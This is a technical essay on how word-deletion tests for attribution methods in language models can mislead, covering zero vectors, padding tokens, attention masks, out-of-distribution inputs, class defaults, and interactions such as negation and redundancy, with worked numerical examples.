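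The scores in the second row are those in the first with 3 subtracted from each. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the softmax output, so without the zeroed word the two cases would be identical. But the zeroed word's score stays at 0, so lowering the other scores shifts attention toward it. In the second case it gets most of the attention and contributes nothing, because its value is zero. The other words' contributions shrink to about a third of what they would have been under an attention mask.

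The zeroed position also collects information from earlier words. Its query is zero, so it divides its attention equally among all available positions. If it is the tenth token, it receives a tenth of each of the nine earlier values. Llama adds the result of the attention step to the position's zero vector, which then holds a blend of the earlier words. From the second layer on, later positions can draw on this blend.

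This derivation depends on the model having no biases. In a decoder-only model with biases on its queries and keys, a zeroed word's score would generally not be 0.

If a tester zeroed every token of the prompt, the values would stay at zero all the way through Llama, and the model would give every token in its vocabulary the same probability. Huang and Chan use an all-zero input as the reference point for their scores. In an LSTM or BERT, an all-zero input generally doesn't produce equal probabilities.

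Huang and Chan also distinguish two ways of running the altered input. In what they call dynamic routing, the model recomputes its attention, with the effects just described. In fixed routing, they reuse the attention shares from the original sentence. The zeroed word can't gain attention this way, so a change in the output mainly reflects the missing content. However, its position still takes in information from other words after the first layer. Fixed routing also combines attention from one sentence with content from another, which the model would not normally do. Huang and Chan used dynamic routing for their main results.

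### What slicing out and attention masks change

Cutting a word out avoids these leftovers but changes how the network processes the remaining words. In BERT, each token after the cut shifts to an earlier position and gets a different position embedding. Llama encodes position through the distance between tokens, so words on opposite sides of the cut become closer, while distances within each side stay the same. An LSTM skips a step and computes the next word's gates using the hidden state from before the cut.

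Mylonas and colleagues illustrate the effect with a sentence in which "is" stands between "metric" and "amazing". In the original sentence, the share of attention from "metric" to "amazing" is 0.07. Deleting "is" raises the share to 0.12, which they attribute to the two words becoming neighbours. Replacing "is" with the unknown token gives a share of 0.08. They recommend the unknown token because it disturbs the context less.

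Part of that rise could occur even if no word changed position. Attention shares add up to one, so removing "is" shifts the attention from "metric" to "is" onto the remaining words. If those words split it in proportion to their existing shares, this would explain the whole rise only if the share of "is" had been about 0.42.

This example also covers only one pair of words, and a steady attention share doesn't make the replacement neutral. The unknown token has its own embedding and passes on a value computed from it, although Mylonas and colleagues describe it as cancelling the removed word's influence. BERT's tokeniser breaks most unfamiliar words into known pieces, so the unknown token rarely appears in ordinary text and the model has had little chance to learn how to process it.

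Setting the attention mask to 0 comes closest to removing a word's content while leaving the other words in place. Hase and colleagues do this by multiplying the removed token's attention weight by 0 and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to one. The other words keep their position embeddings. If the mask applies in every layer, no other position receives information from the removed word. A classifier that averages over all positions would also have to leave the masked position out of the average.

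The network still receives an unusual input, with a gap in the position numbers where the word was. In BERT's inputs, masked positions are normally only padding, which usually comes at the end of a text.

The number 0 can also cause confusion. Testers usually follow the convention in the *Glossary* of Hugging Face, the company behind a widely used software library for these models. In that convention, the mask tells the model which tokens to attend to, and 0 means "ignore". Inside the network, however, the mask is a number added to the attention score. In the formula that Mylonas and colleagues give, 0 leaves the score unchanged and a very large negative number blocks the token.

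### When "zero" means token number zero

A tokeniser gives each token in its vocabulary a number, and in BERT's tokeniser number 0 is the padding token. "Replacing a word with zero" can therefore mean either setting its embedding to zero or setting its token number to 0, which makes the model look up the padding token's embedding.

Kim and colleagues describe existing methods as replacing a token with "zero, i.e., [the padding] token", and they call this baseline zero erasure. They attribute the method to Li and colleagues, who in 2016 described setting the embedding's dimensions to zero instead. The two operations give the network the same word vector only if the padding token's embedding is all zeros.

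Whether the padding token's vector is all zeros depends on the model and how it was set up. The original Llama 2 had no padding token. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* tells users to add one and recommends a setting for the embedding layer that makes the new token's output zero. This setting fills the token's row with zeros when the software creates the layer, but loading trained weights afterwards can overwrite that row. A tester can check by printing the vector.

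Even if the padding vector were all zeros, a padded position in BERT would not be empty, because the model also adds position and segment embeddings. The attention mask matters more. Software normally masks padding, so other positions don't attend to it and its embedding has no effect on them. If a tester puts a padding token in the middle of a sentence and leaves its attention mask at 1, the model attends to a token it normally ignores.

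*Silent Tokens, Loud Effects* examines what happens when language models process padding that should have been masked. In models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, even small amounts of this padding shifted the internal representations, and smaller models generated worse text. The experiments added padding rather than replacing words, so they don't measure the error in a deletion test, but they are evidence against treating the padding token as a blank. A researcher repeating a deletion test that used "zero" would need to know whether this meant a vector of zeros or token number 0, and how the attention mask was set.

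## Does confidence fall because evidence is gone or because the input is strange?

A sentence with a zero vector or a padding token in the middle is out-of-distribution, meaning it is unlike the inputs the model was trained on. If unfamiliarity alone can change the output, a deletion test will include that change in the measured effect of the removed word.

Kim and colleagues raised this problem for text in 2020 with the review sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun", which a classifier gave a 0.979 probability of being positive. The probability fell to 0.890 when they replaced the second comma with BERT's padding token, but only to 0.977 when they replaced it with the word "a". The comma was missing both times, so nearly all of the 0.089 drop that might be attributed to losing the comma came from the padding token.

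The same problem appeared, to a lesser degree, across many sentences. Kim and colleagues used the Stanford treebank's tags for single words to identify neutral words and check their scores, measured as changes in the base-2 logarithm of the odds. Over 500 explanations, neutral words averaged 0.175 when the padding token replaced them and 0.053 under input marginalisation, the group's own method. The comma is an extreme case, since it would score about 2.5 on this scale, roughly fourteen times the padding average.

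The neutral-word figures are weaker evidence than the comma. Human annotators assigned the tags, and a classifier may have learned to rely on a word that people consider neutral, such as a director's name. A low score for such a word matches human judgment but may not reflect what the classifier uses. Kim and colleagues' method also counts the original word among the possible substitutes, which pulls all its scores towards zero, including those of words that matter.

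### A sum with a known answer

Nobody knows the true relevance of "clearly" to a sentiment classifier, so in 2019 Arras and colleagues built a task in which they knew which inputs mattered. They gave small LSTMs sequences in which every position had two slots, one holding a number and the other a zero. At two positions the number was in the first slot, and the network had to add those two numbers or, in a second version, subtract the later from the earlier. At all other positions the number was in the second slot and did not affect the correct answer. The researchers trained 50 networks for each version, and the networks made almost no errors on new sequences.

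A correct explanation should give all the relevance to the two numbers being added or subtracted. Leave-one-out, which here set one position at a time to zero, gave them 99.8 per cent on addition but 25.4 per cent on subtraction. The test sequences had 13 or 14 positions, so an even spread would have given the two numbers about 15 per cent. LRP-all and gradient times input gave them more than 98 per cent on both tasks.

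Arras and colleagues suspect that removing one of the two relevant numbers disrupted the subtraction networks because they had been trained only on sequences containing both. This can't be the whole explanation, because about three quarters of the relevance went to filler positions, and zeroing a filler leaves both relevant numbers in place. But zeroing a filler also creates a position with zeros in both slots, which no training sequence contained. In the subtraction task every filler was between 0.5 and 1, so the networks may have come to depend on a positive filler to keep their memory steady. In the addition task the fillers could be positive or negative, which would have made it harder to depend on their sign. This is a guess, but it would explain why the same unfamiliar vector did almost no harm in addition.

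Contextual decomposition, which deletes nothing, also did badly on subtraction, with 49.4 per cent. Arras and colleagues attribute this to the method's approximation of the LSTM's gates. A low score on subtraction therefore does not by itself show that strange inputs were the cause.

Arras and colleagues consider the task a necessary but not sufficient check before trusting a method on data where the true relevance is unclear. Leave-one-out fails that check, yet it sets the ceiling of 100 in the same paper's sentiment test. A sentiment classifier has many more hidden units and has seen far more varied inputs, so it may cope better with a missing word. The sentiment test can't show whether it does, because it judges leave-one-out's scores by the damage that deleting words causes, and an artefact that raised the scores would also raise the damage.

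### Can a tester separate the two causes?

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) argued that performance could fall after deletion because information is lost or because the input no longer resembles the training data, and that a tester can't tell which without retraining. In tests on photographs, they replaced a random 90 per cent of the input with average colour values, and an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53 per cent.

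The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore held enough information to classify most of the photographs, but the original network could not use it. Retraining reduced the 76-point fall to 13 points. The proportions are unlikely to be the same for text, because neighbouring pixels often carry similar information, while a ten-word review with nine words missing may have no sentiment left to recover. The retrained networks are also different models, so their accuracy shows what information was available, not how the original network used it.

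Hooker and colleagues also tested the argument on artificial data. Each example had 16 features, and only the first four carried any information about the label:

$$x_i=0.1\,a_i\,z+d_i\,\eta+\text{a little further noise}$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th feature, $z$ is the signal, and the label is positive when $z$ is above zero. The noise $\eta$ affects all 16 features. The weights $a_i$ and $d_i$ are the same for every example, and $a_i$ is zero except for the first four features. Hooker and colleagues deleted features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. The original linear model's accuracy still fell quickly, while retrained models lost no accuracy until the informative features were deleted too. They concluded that the test without retraining had given a good score to a completely wrong ranking.

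That conclusion is open to question, because the "uninformative" features carry the shared noise, and a linear model can use them to subtract it from the other four. In a simpler case with two features, $x_1=0.1z+\eta$ and $x_2=\eta$, the difference $x_1-x_2$ equals $0.1z$ and always has the right sign. Although $x_2$ alone has no bearing on the label, setting it to zero leaves the model with $0.1z+\eta$, where the noise is ten times as strong as the signal, and the model is then right only about 53 per cent of the time. Hooker and colleagues' ranking was the worst possible guide to the label, but it was not necessarily the worst guide to what the original model computed, which is what matters for faithfulness.

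### The objection from the random seed

Hase and colleagues reject the claim that the cause of the change in output is ambiguous. The tester took one trained model, replaced some words and saw the output change, so the replacement caused the change. What would have happened if such inputs had been familiar is a question about a different model, trained on different data.

They still object to strange inputs because they consider explanations based on them "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg that they use for explanations that convey a different kind of information from what people expect. They say people expect a highlighted word to reflect what the model learned from data about evidence for and against a class. People don't expect it to reflect the model's prior (its tendencies before it saw the training data) or the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the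 order of the training examples. But these factors largely determine the output where training provided no examples.

Their illustration is a BERT classifier trained on a sentiment dictionary, so that every input is a single word. Replacing the word with the mask token always produces the same input, a lone mask, which the classifier never met in that training. Every relevance score then depends on the model's answer to an input about which the dictionary taught it nothing. Two invented models that differ only in their random seed show how much this can matter:

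| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that "superb" is positive | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Probability that "dreadful" is negative | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Probability that the lone mask is positive | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Fall in confidence when the mask replaces "superb" | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Fall in confidence when the mask replaces "dreadful" | 0.48 | 0.88 |

The two models agree on both words, but a deletion test would suggest that "superb" hardly matters to the second model and "dreadful" matters enormously.

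Hase and colleagues also offer indirect evidence from full sentences. They compared ordinary BERT classifiers with ones also trained on texts with many tokens removed. On sentiment sentences short enough to check every possible set of words, the highest possible comprehensiveness was 56.3 points for the ordinary models and 49.3 for the others. They think strange inputs make it easier to find a set of words whose removal drives confidence to an extreme. But the extra training may also have taught the models to make better use of the remaining words, so that removing a few would lower confidence less. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the seed.

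The seed also affects how a model handles ordinary sentences, as Hase and colleagues acknowledge. If one trained model relies on "plot" and another doesn't, only because their seeds differ, a faithful explanation should show the difference. The seed's influence is therefore not a fault in itself, and the objection has to rest on the input being unlike anything in training. Sarpong and Commey treat a trained model as one sample from a learning algorithm and argue that relevance scores should reflect the resulting uncertainty, although they consider how to do this an open problem. A tester could at least train several models and report how much the scores vary.

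Some researchers avoid the dispute through how they define influence. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) defines the influence of a set of tokens on a language model as the effect of removing them. If the method of removal is part of the definition, Kim and colleagues' comma did influence the classifier, and there is no artefact to explain. This definition is consistent, and it suits someone who wants to predict what the model will do when part of a prompt is missing. It doesn't help a reader who sees a highlighted comma and concludes that the model treated the comma as praise.

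Hase and colleagues are right that the replacement caused the change in output, but this doesn't show how much of the change another replacement would also have produced. In the comma example, another replacement produced almost none of it.

### What a random baseline cancels

One defence of the deletion test is that random deletion also creates strange inputs. If this strangeness lowers confidence by the same amount whichever words are deleted, any larger drop from deleting the top-ranked words must come from the choice of words.

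This works for deciding which of two rankings is better, provided that strangeness really does lower confidence equally for both. It does not give the right size for the difference, because effects on probability don't simply add. Suppose a two-class classifier has a confidence of 0.95, or log odds of about 2.94 (using natural logarithms from here on). Suppose also that any deletion lowers the log odds by 1 through strangeness alone, that a random word carries no evidence, and that the top-ranked word carries evidence worth 2 in log odds.

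| Deletion | Log odds | Confidence | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.94 | 0.95 | – |
| Random word | 1.94 | 0.87 | 0.08 |
| Top-ranked word | −0.06 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Top-ranked word, if deletion had no side effect | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.23 |

Subtracting the random baseline leaves 0.39, well above the 0.23 that losing the evidence alone would cause. The strangeness of the input lowers confidence more once the evidence is gone, because the same change in log odds moves a probability further near 0.5 than near 1.

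If the side effect of removal differs between words, even the ranking of the methods can change. Suppose one method picks a word that carries 2 units of evidence and has a side effect of 0.2, while another picks a word with 1.5 units of evidence and a side effect of 1. The second method scores higher, 2.5 to 2.2, although its word carried less evidence. Such differences in side effects are likely, because embedding length affects an LSTM's gates and because cutting a verb damages a sentence more than cutting an adverb.

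A closer control would match each top-ranked word with a random word of the same part of speech and a similar embedding length. This would remove the measurable differences, but the control word might also carry evidence.

No baseline helps once accuracy is close to its minimum. In Hooker and colleagues' tests on photographs, deleting 90 per cent of the pixels at random reduced accuracy to 0.5 per cent, so even a perfect ranking could hardly have lowered it further. Accuracy on short reviews can reach a similar floor after a few deletions, which is a reason to compare rankings over the first one or two words.

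### Confidence without evidence

Strange inputs can also leave a model's confidence high when it should fall. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018), Feng, Wallace and colleagues used a method they call input reduction. They removed the words that seemed to matter least, one at a time, for as long as the model's prediction stayed the same.

The words that remained often made no sense. One model had to answer "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a paragraph about the inventor Nikola Tesla. Feng and colleagues reduced the question to the single word "did", and the model still gave the right answer, while its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Under the sufficiency formula, "did" scores 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13, which is better than keeping the whole question. Across all the questions, an average of 2.3 words remained. When people tried to answer the reduced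 questions, their score fell from 80.6 to 31.7.

Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. Training rewards a model for confident correct answers to real inputs but does not penalize confidence on fragments. They found similar behaviour in versions of the model saved early in training, so they doubt that longer or better training of the usual kind would fix it.

In a deletion test, this kind of overconfidence makes removed words look unimportant. Feng and colleagues also tested the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" with a paragraph that says where two teams practiced. Without "Broncos", the question could refer to either team, but the model's confidence stayed at about 0.9. Feng and colleagues see this as a fault in the model rather than in leave-one-out, because the model did give the team's name little weight and the low score shows that. A surprising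 deletion result is therefore not necessarily wrong.

Input reduction also selects for unusually misleading fragments, because it chooses each deletion to preserve the prediction. A test that removes the top-ranked words instead deletes those expected to affect the prediction most. Feng and colleagues report similar results for sentiment analysis but give no figures. They focused on tasks with paired inputs, such as a question and a paragraph, where a single remaining word is obviously not enough. This is less obvious in sentiment analysis, because a person who saw only "superb" would also guess that the review was positive.

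Another result from Feng and colleagues limits how much Hase and colleagues can attribute to the seed. Feng and colleagues took 150 reduced sentences from a three-class task, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and gave them to a second model with a different architecture. It made the same prediction 81.3 per cent of the time. If the responses to these fragments came mainly from the seed, two separately trained models should have agreed far less often. Both had presumably learned associations between single words and labels from the same data. But the fragments still contained real words, so we can infer little from this result about zero vectors and mask tokens.

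### The prediction on an empty review

As a tester deletes more words, the output moves towards the model's prediction for an empty input. That prediction is seldom neutral, because it reflects how common each class was in training, the model's learned biases and how well its probabilities match its accuracy.

Suppose a classifier gives an empty review a probability of 0.80 of being positive. This may be perfectly reasonable if 80 per cent of its training reviews were positive. It still makes the same deletion test far more sensitive for one sentiment than for the other:

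| Review | Confidence in predicted class, full text | Confidence in that class, no text | Fall after deleting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Negative | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

Because the model defaults to positive, an explanation of the positive review could list every word the model used and still appear weak. An explanation of the negative review can score well just because the tester deletes enough text for the model to return to that default. Sufficiency has the opposite bias, since the model stays fairly confident about the positive review whichever words the tester keeps.

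*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) reports an extreme case in which a classifier for personal attacks in Wikipedia comments predicted "no attack" for an empty text. As a result, an explanation containing no words counted as almost perfectly sufficient for the harmless comment "makes sense . have a good one .".

They propose measuring the fall on an empty input, which they call the null difference, and dividing comprehensiveness by it:

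$$\text{normalised comprehensiveness}=\frac{p_c(x)-p_c(x\setminus R)}{p_c(x)-p_c(\varnothing)}$$

Here $\varnothing$ is the empty text and $R$ is the rationale. In the invented example, falls of 0.12 for the positive review and 0.60 for the negative one both become 0.8. Carton and colleagues limit the result to between 0 and 1.

They applied this normalisation to passages that people had marked as evidence, using RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT. In a fact-checking task, removing the evidence had more effect for refuted claims than for supported ones, and normalising evened out the difference. In film reviews, removing the marked passages had more effect for negative reviews than for positive ones, even after normalising. The model's default prediction can therefore cause a gap between the classes, but a gap may also have another cause.

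The correction is unreliable when the model is nearly as confident about an empty text as about the full one, because the denominator is then close to zero and tiny changes produce large scores. Confidence in a partly deleted review can also fall below confidence in an empty one. If a tester removes "brilliant" from "brilliant but dull", the remaining words are evidence against the positive class. The empty prediction also depends on the replacement function, so a tester who replaces words with zero vectors should measure it on a sequence of zero vectors rather than a text of length zero.

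Two rankings of the same sentence share the same end point, so the default doesn't favour either ranking there. The default matters when a tester averages over a test set. With the classifier in the table, confidence can fall five times as far for negative reviews as for positive ones, so a method that explains negative reviews well may get the best average score even if it explains positive ones badly.

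### The same problem in large language models

Deletion tests are still used for large language models. *DMDIntel* (2026) replaces the top-ranked tokens with whitespace and treats the resulting falls in accuracy and confidence as confirmation that its method finds the most critical parts of the input. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that deleting tokens can shift the input away from the training distribution and notes that many testers insert a baseline token to keep the length stable. This keeps later words in their places, but the baseline token may itself be unfamiliar there.

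Testers of language models often score a fixed response by the logarithm of its probability, which can magnify the effect of a small disturbance. Suppose an odd prompt makes each token of a 20-token response 5 per cent less likely. The probability of the whole response then falls to $0.95^{20}$, or about 36 per cent, of its original value. The probability of a one-token verdict such as "Positive" would fall by only 5 per cent.

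Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. They study missingness bias, the shift in a model's predictions towards particular classes when features are removed. In one of their examples, an image model correctly found a tumour in a brain scan but switched to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant regions and left the tumour visible. They also tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two sets of medical questions, replacing between 0 and 90 per cent of the words with the string "UNKWORDS".

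Their measure compares how often the model predicts each class on masked and on complete inputs. With $P$ for the class frequencies on masked inputs and $Q$ for those on complete ones, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}$$

If a sentiment model classified half of a set of complete reviews as positive and 80 per cent of the masked ones as positive, the measure would be about 0.19. If masking instead turned 20 positive predictions negative and 20 negative ones positive, the measure would be zero because the totals would not change. The measure therefore detects an overall shift toward one label but can miss changes that differ from text to text.

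Sridhar and colleagues reduced the bias on language, images and tables without changing the model. They passed the model's output scores through a single learned linear adjustment, fitted so that the prediction on a masked input matched the model's original prediction on the complete input. They conclude that the bias is often a superficial feature of the outputs. That seems right for the part they could remove, since an adjustment that uses only the output scores can only correct effects that masked inputs share. It can't correct a side effect specific to removing "horrible". It may also restore too much confidence, because it is trained to recover the original class even when the masked words decided that class.

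## What goes wrong when words depend on one another?

A word-deletion test can mislead even when every shortened sentence looks like ordinary text, because deleting one word can change the effect of the others. For example, deleting "not" from "The film is not good" leaves "The film is good". That kind of sentence is common in a sentiment classifier's training data, but "good" is no longer negated.

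### Deleting "not" creates evidence

Take a two-class model with these invented confidences:

| Words left | Confidence in "negative" | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| not good | 0.88 | – |
| good | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| not | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| neither | 0.50 | 0.38 |

Deleting "not" lowers the model's confidence by 0.76, twice as much as deleting both "not" and "good". The drop therefore reflects more than the loss of evidence. Half of it brings confidence down to 0.50, where the model has no evidence either way. The other half occurs because "good" now counts as praise.

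The test ranks "not" far above "good", although the prediction depends on the two words together. Over two deletions, the order "not", "good" has an AOPC of 0.57 and the reverse order 0.32. An explanation that gave both words the same score could get either result, depending on how the software breaks ties. Comprehensiveness even gives the more complete explanation a lower score. It is 0.76 when only "not" is highlighted and 0.38 when the whole phrase is.

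The 0.76 accurately describes how the model responds to deleting "not", and someone who wants to flip the label could use it. But it doesn't measure the share of the original prediction that came from "not".

Huang and Chan give a harder case, the phrase "very little positive" from a negative film review. Deleting "little" leaves "very positive", which is stronger praise than "positive" alone.

### What the negation heatmaps imply for deletion

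In 2019 Arras and colleagues examined how their bi-LSTM combines such words. They built short phrases for this, because an odd heatmap for a real sentence can come from a bad explanation or from a mistake by the model. They took the 50 words that the model rated most clearly positive, and another 50 for negative, and combined them with negations and intensifiers that it rated neutral. They then kept the phrases whose combined meaning the model recognised and averaged the LRP-all scores, with the predicted class as the target:

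| Type of phrase | Predicted class | Average relevance | Phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| not good | negative | not 2.5, good −1.4 | 213 |
| very good | very positive | very 1.1, good 4.5 | 347 |
| very bad | very negative | very 0.8, bad 4.3 | 173 |
| not very good | negative | not 2.74, very −0.34, good −2.00 | 1,745 |

The words in the table stand for groups. "Not" covers "neither", "never", "nobody", "none" and "nor".

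These selection rules make the effect of deletion predictable, because cutting one word from a two-word phrase leaves a single word whose class is already known. A phrase like "not good" would become positive without "not" and neutral without "good". Deleting either word would remove the label "negative" from all 213 phrases, so a deletion curve based on accuracy could not distinguish the two words. LRP-all scores them very differently, and it treats "good" as evidence against the negative class even though the negative label depends on "good" being there.

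LRP divides up the score that the model gave this phrase, while deletion compares the phrase with a different one. The deletion test for misclassified sentences conflates the two, because it is based on the assumption that removing words with negative relevance raises the target class's score. Removing "good" from these phrases would lower that score.

Intensifiers cause a milder version of the problem. Deleting "very" from "very good" changes the label from "very positive" to "positive", and deleting "good" changes it to "neutral". Each change counts as one error in five-class accuracy, although LRP-all gives "good" about four times the relevance of "very".

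The heatmaps cover only phrases that the model handled well. Before filtering, the model classified 60 per cent of the negated positive words as negative and 14 per cent as positive. It classified negated negative words, as in "not bad", as negative or very negative 99 per cent of the time, so Arras and colleagues left them out. Deleting "not" from "not bad" would rarely have changed this model's label, and a tester would have been right to conclude that "not" hardly mattered there.

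The relevance of a negation in this model depends on its context. Arras and colleagues found in the 2017 heatmaps that "n't" counted against the target class "very negative" when it came before "waste" and in favour of that class when it came before "funny".

### Either word would have been enough

Redundancy has the opposite effect and makes words that matter look unimportant. Suppose a review calls a film "funny" and "clever", and either word is enough for 0.88 confidence in "positive". Deleting one of them leaves the confidence at 0.88, while deleting both lowers it to 0.50. A test that deletes one word at a time would therefore score "funny" and "clever" the same as "film", which has no effect on the confidence.

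| Words deleted | Fall for the order funny, clever, film | Fall for the order funny, film, clever |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Average | **0.25** | **0.13** |

Both rankings contain the same three words, but the second scores half as much because it puts "film" between the two that matter. If the tester stopped after two deletions, the second ranking would score zero. And if deleting "film" lowered confidence by even 0.01, leave-one-out would rank "film" above both "funny" and "clever". Retraining doesn't solve the problem, since a new model can learn from whichever word remains.

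Some apparent redundancy comes only from the probability scale, which compresses changes near 1. If each word adds 2 in log odds, confidence is 0.98 with both words, 0.88 with one and 0.50 with neither, so the first deletion lowers confidence by 0.10 and the second by 0.38. A tester can avoid this distortion by recording log odds, but when either word alone is enough to produce the full score, the first deletion still has no effect.

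Real classifiers can be redundant in the stronger sense. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, studied LSTMs that predict ratings from beer reviews. Their procedure masks words one at a time by replacing them with an average embedding, each time masking the word whose removal lowers the prediction least. It then restores words, starting with the last one masked, until the prediction passes a threshold. The restored words are a sufficient set on their own. The procedure then masks this set in the full review and, if the prediction from the remaining words still passes the threshold, searches for another set.

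One review contained three separate sets of words, each sufficient for a positive aroma rating. If a tester deleted every word in the first set, the rating would stay above the threshold. An explanation that highlighted exactly those words would therefore do well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness, which is the conflict Shanklin and colleagues described. The sets come from heavily masked reviews, which are unusual inputs, but the rating stays above the threshold when only the first set is deleted and most of the review is still in place.

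*UNMASK* (2026) gives a reason to expect the same in film reviews. It describes the top ten features it found for SST-2, the two-class version of the Stanford treebank, as rules that apply when a sentence contains any word or phrase on a list. One list for positive reviews includes "best", "terrific", "perfect" and "stellar". If a sentence contains two words from the list, the rule still applies after one is deleted. The rules don't show how often that happens, and it should be less common in short sentences.

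### The lead over the runner-up

A convolutional network can produce redundancy through max pooling, the step that keeps only each filter's strongest response. If $r_{(1)}$ is the strongest response and $r_{(2)}$ the next strongest from a window that does not contain the deleted word, then deleting a word from the winning window lowers the filter's output by

$$r_{(1)}-r_{(2)}$$

provided that none of the altered windows responds more strongly than $r_{(2)}$. Suppose a filter gives 2.4 for a window with "brilliant". If the runner-up is a window with "superb" at 2.1, deleting "brilliant" costs 0.3. If the runner-up is a dull window at 0.2, the same deletion costs 2.2. The filter responded to "brilliant" in exactly the same way both times, so the deletion measures only its lead.

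Deleting "superb" while "brilliant" is still present doesn't change this filter's maximum response, because "brilliant" produces the larger response. A small change to the smaller response doesn't alter the maximum either, so gradient-based scores for "superb" through this filter are also zero until "brilliant" is deleted. Other filters may respond to "superb", which would make the effect weaker in a full network.

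Carter and colleagues mathematically analyze a related case, in which a model takes the maximum over separate groups of words and each group is just sufficient to pass the threshold. Their procedure finds every group. Deleting any single word leaves the decision unchanged, so a leave-one-out test that recorded only whether the decision changed would miss every group.

### Measuring the dependence

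For two words $a$ and $b$, let $e$ be the change in the model's log odds when it receives the words in addition to the rest of the sentence. The simplest measure of their interaction is

$$e(a,b)-e(a)-e(b)$$

The interaction between two words is the score for the pair minus the score for each word alone. It is zero when the words contribute separately. For "not good", with "negative" as the target, it is 1.99 − 0.49 − (−1.99) = 3.49, because the pair scores higher than the sum of the two words' separate scores. For "funny" and "clever", it is 1.99 − 1.99 − 1.99 = −1.99, because the second word adds nothing to the first.

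Jansma (2025), in *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components*, splits this further. Redundancy, $R$, is the effect that either word can achieve alone, and synergy is what only the combination achieves:

$$\text{synergy}=e(a,b)-e(a)-e(b)+R$$

A word's unique effect is whatever it does alone beyond $R$. Jansma added words to 25 openings such as "this movie is" and recorded the raw positivity score from a classifier built on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The words in "horribly bad" were strongly redundant, while in "really bad" the negative effect came from "bad" alone. "Not bad" had strong positive synergy, and this classifier, unlike the 2017 bi-LSTM, recognised the negation. The phrase also had some negative redundancy, because the model associated both words with negative reviews.

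Jansma chose these phrases to illustrate the three patterns, so they don't show how common each one is. The number of components also grows quickly, from 4 for two words to 18 for three and 166 for four, and Jansma puts the method's practical limit at about five words.

Results from adding words may also not apply to deleting them. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, edited SST-2 sentences and tested how well attribution scores identified the internal features of GPT-2 Small that had changed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, performance was 0.792 when the edit added a sentiment clause and 0.520 when it deleted a sentiment word. These figures concern features inside the network, not word rankings, but they are a reason for caution about applying Jansma's results to deletion.

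Xie and Al-Moubayed deleted a word only if it was the single sentiment word in its sentence, which avoids the most obvious redundancy. Still, the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word moved in the expected direction only 77 per cent of the time. Words outside the sentiment list may have expressed some of the opinion.

An explanation with one score per word can't show how words depend on one another. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes alternatives that score pairs of words or pairs of longer passages. But a 20-word sentence has 190 pairs of words, which is a lot to show a reader.

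### When the ranking goes stale

Most deletion tests rank the words once, on the full sentence, and do not update the ranking as words are deleted. Kong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness*, still do this for a model that combines text, audio and video. They hide one position at a time, rank the positions by the effect, and then delete up to 80 per cent of them in that order. The fall in the predicted class's probability, summarised over the whole curve, was 0.137, compared with 0.024 for random orders. The ranking therefore contains information, but the later deletions rely on scores measured when only one position was hidden.

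Scores computed on the full phrase "not good" no longer hold after the first deletion. Deleting "good" from the full phrase lowers the model's confidence in "negative" by 0.26, so the word counts as support for that prediction. Once "not" has been deleted, however, deleting "good" raises that confidence from 0.12 to 0.50. A test that follows the original ranking still deletes "good", which reverses half of the drop caused by deleting "not".

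The sentence "it never fails to engage us" shows how this can happen in a real model. Its true class is "very positive", but the bi-LSTM classified it as "very negative". Arras and colleagues suspect that the strong sentiment of "fails" overshadowed "never". The model gave "fails to engage us" the same label, so "never" apparently made no difference. But it labelled "engages us" positive and "never engages us" negative, so "never" does affect the label when "fails" is absent.

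With the true class as the target, LRP gives "fails" a strongly negative score, so the test for misclassified sentences would delete it early. That leaves "it never to engage us". If the model treats this like "never engages us", the prediction stays negative, and the test doesn't show that LRP found the word behind the mistake. The original ranking also gives no reason to delete "never" next, because "never" was inactive when LRP computed the scores.

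Recomputing the scores after every deletion partly solves this problem. In the max-pooling example, "superb" gets its proper score once "brilliant" is deleted. But recomputed leave-one-out still gives "funny" and "clever" zero until one of them is deleted, so it deletes any word with even a slight effect before either of them. Deleting the least important words first works better here, because one of the pair is removed early without changing the prediction, and the prediction then depends on the other.

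Carter and colleagues search this way, and they compared the result with rankings computed once on the full review. When all methods kept the same number of words, the words kept under the fixed rankings often fell far short of the threshold, and the fixed rankings needed more words to pass it. One of these rankings came from masking each word separately, so comparing against it isolates the effect of recomputing fairly well. The overall comparison favours their procedure, though, because it searches directly for small sets that pass the threshold.

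Recomputing the ranking also changes what is being tested. A fixed ranking tests the one heatmap the user sees, for the full sentence, while a recomputed ranking tests a series of explanations for ever shorter sentences, most of which the user never sees. Recomputing is suited to measuring how quickly a method can find decisive words, but it takes more model runs. To delete three words from a 20-word sentence, leave-one-out needs 20 altered runs for a fixed ranking and 20 + 19 + 18 = 57 if the ranking is recomputed before each later deletion.

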